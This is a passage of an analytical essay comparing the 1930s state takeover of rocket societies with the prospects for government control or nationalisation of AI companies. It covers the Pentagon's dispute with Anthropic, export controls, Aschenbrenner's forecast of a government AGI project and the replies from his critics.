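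No president has used the Act this way, and a company would certainly sue. But the courts may be less of an obstacle than Anthropic's victory in San Francisco suggests. According to the law firm Steptoe, the appeals court in Washington asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and it read unclear wording in the government's favour because the case involved national security. In November *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warned contractors that they risked breaching their contracts if they used Claude in government work.

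The government can also restrict sales abroad. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. The controls were brief, but they applied to the models themselves rather than to a weapon built with them, so officials were already treating a commercial product as sensitive.

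AI companies need land, electricity and permits for their data centres, which gives officials another form of leverage over them. Berlin ended the lease of the Raketenflugplatz over a water bill, and a refused grid connection could do similar damage to an AI company. The companies have more choice of location than Nebel had. They build where electricity is available and there are few regulators, and plan sites in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to The New Atlantis. But they would still need American permission to ship the most advanced chips there.

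So far the government has closed off very little to AGI developers. The Pentagon took away one customer, while the German Army took away nearly every other way to build a rocket. Harris and Cho found that the government's action against Anthropic made contractors cautious but also brought a surge of public users to Claude. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. The company went public in November, and its market value rose to $1.8 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

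AI companies also have political allies, which the rocket amateurs never had. Trade associations backed Anthropic in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against government control or ownership of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control, always for the same reasons, such as safety, security and jobs. But the industry's political influence does not protect every company in it. The former officials warned that the appeal ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor".

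### Hiring companies one by one

The Pentagon cannot offer an AI researcher anything comparable to what Becker offered von Braun. Becker had better equipment than the amateurs, but a researcher who left OpenAI for the government would give up the best equipment, because the companies own the large computers that researchers need. The companies also pay far more. Caroline Zier moved in the opposite direction, from the Pentagon to OpenAI.

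But an army may not need many people. The German programme ran for its first year with three people, and the OpenAI staff with security clearances are also few. A government could learn a lot from a few dozen well-placed engineers without hiring any of them.

The Pentagon has had more success in choosing between companies, and a company that refuses its terms has to expect a rival to accept. When Anthropic refused, OpenAI signed an agreement the same day. By 1 May 2026 the department had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Becker did much the same with people when he passed over Nebel and chose von Braun. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one way, because it won a written limit on surveillance, while von Braun is not known to have asked for any limits.

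### Forecasts of absorption

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that the state will take over AGI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

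He thinks the government might nationalise the companies outright, but he does not expect it to. He imagines something closer to its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud providers and the state. His plan would still amount to capture in most respects, because researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and the government would restrict access to their discoveries. Private firms might keep owning much of the equipment.

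His main argument is that a private company could not protect a trained model from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, because the model is a file and whoever steals it has the whole product. He also argues that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that competing start-ups will cut corners on safety. The rocket history best supports the argument about theft, because secrecy was also the Army's main reason for bringing rocket work in-house.

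Critics replied in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's argument would apply equally to electricity, steel and computing, which armies depend on but governments still buy from private suppliers. Governments keep only the last steps secret, such as a bomber's blueprints. AI might likewise be a general supply of intelligence that an army combines with its own secret data. Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that electricity has no choke point like a $100 billion computing cluster, which a government can monitor much as it monitors uranium enrichment. Others thought governments might want what he predicted but be unable to get it, because too many people might have capable models by the time governments took notice.

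By early December 2026 no merger had happened, and the researchers were still in their own offices. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton wants companies to report incidents and take responsibility for their products but does not want to hold back their work, which is a regulator's role. In the lawsuits over military AI, the government was pushing a company out of its supply chain, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to bring companies in.

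None of this refutes him, because his dates run to 2028. He also predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. He expected voluntary commitments to lead to a voluntary merger, and the September 2026 accord is at least another such commitment. But Anthropic's stock market listing makes a merger harder, since thousands of outside shareholders would now have to be paid or persuaded.

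Calls for a takeover have also spread beyond people who worry about China. In October 2026, Ackerman (2026) argued from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control what he called a weapon of mass destruction. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, opens with a fictional scenario in which the companies sue to stop a takeover, the Supreme Court sides with the government, and the government seizes OpenAI under emergency powers in 2027. The scenario is no evidence of what the Pentagon plans, but Zweibelson is at least asking military readers to imagine a seizure, whereas an American officer in 1935 would have found the idea of seizing the American Rocket Society absurd.

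### When the state depends on the companies

The government could also depend on the companies, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude suggests. Nobody in the government has built a model as good as the companies' best. Even a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would have to start with the companies' researchers and methods.

Officials also depend on the companies to tell them what the models can do. Clayton called for candid talks to keep the government informed at each step, and under the accord the companies hire their own auditors. Becker, by contrast, soon had his own test stand with proper instruments, so he could measure an engine's thrust himself and no longer had to judge it by watching Nebel's rockets.

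A supplier that a government cannot replace has some power over it. The Gestapo released von Braun because he was indispensable, but being indispensable gave him very little control over how the rocket was used. The Pentagon has reduced its dependence on any one AI company by signing up many. It could depend heavily on the industry as a whole and still be able to punish Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner argues for his project partly on the grounds that private control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might let a chief executive overthrow the government. Nothing in the present evidence comes close to this. A more ordinary version of the danger is familiar from the defence industry, where a few large contractors know more about their aircraft than the air force that flies them, and can charge higher prices as a result.

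### What two dictatorships can prove

One objection to this comparison is that both takeovers happened under dictatorships. The German Army closed the other rocket groups only once Hitler was in power. If the power to close the alternatives was decisive, then the rocket societies are mostly evidence about Hitler's and Stalin's regimes, and an American company that can defend itself in court has little to fear from a similar takeover.

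This is partly right, and the American and British groups support it, but some of what happened did not need a dictator. Becker hired von Braun while Germany was still a republic. In the United States, nobody forced the Caltech group to move from upper-atmosphere research to Army missiles. Its members needed money, and then there was a war. Martin and Halina describe how the Manhattan Project went further, with a democracy taking experts from their jobs and putting them in remote laboratories under strict secrecy. Democracies can also control people and publications in wartime, so peace may protect AI companies as much as the constitution does.

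Another weakness, harder to fix, is that the list was drawn from two successful takeovers, so its conditions were bound to hold in both. Four countries are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Germany and the Soviet Union differed from the United States and Britain in many other ways, and a historian who started from the telegraph or the aeroplane would probably have written a different list.

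Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argue against such comparisons in general, warning that a famous example lends its authority to whatever people compare with it and limits the questions they ask. The AI debate supports their warning. Aschenbrenner, who expects a government project, compares AI to the atomic bomb, while his critics, who don't expect one, compare it to electricity. Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal under private ownership until governments had to regulate it. People who compare AI developers with the rocket societies usually do so because they already fear a military takeover.

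In 2019, Martin and Halina argued that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's, which they put at about $30 billion in total. That comparison is now out of date, because Anthropic alone has since earned more than that from customers in nine months. Another of their points has held up better. Everyone at the Manhattan Project knew it had succeeded after the first test explosion, but nobody agrees on how to tell when a company has built AGI. A government that plans to step in when AGI arrives may therefore never agree on when that is.

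Rockets also could not be copied like software. In 1932 Becker needed von Braun because he could learn little from a finished rocket about how to build the next one. A government with a copy of an AI model could run it indefinitely without the company that made it. The government would need the company's staff again only when it wanted a better model, which in this field has usually been within months.
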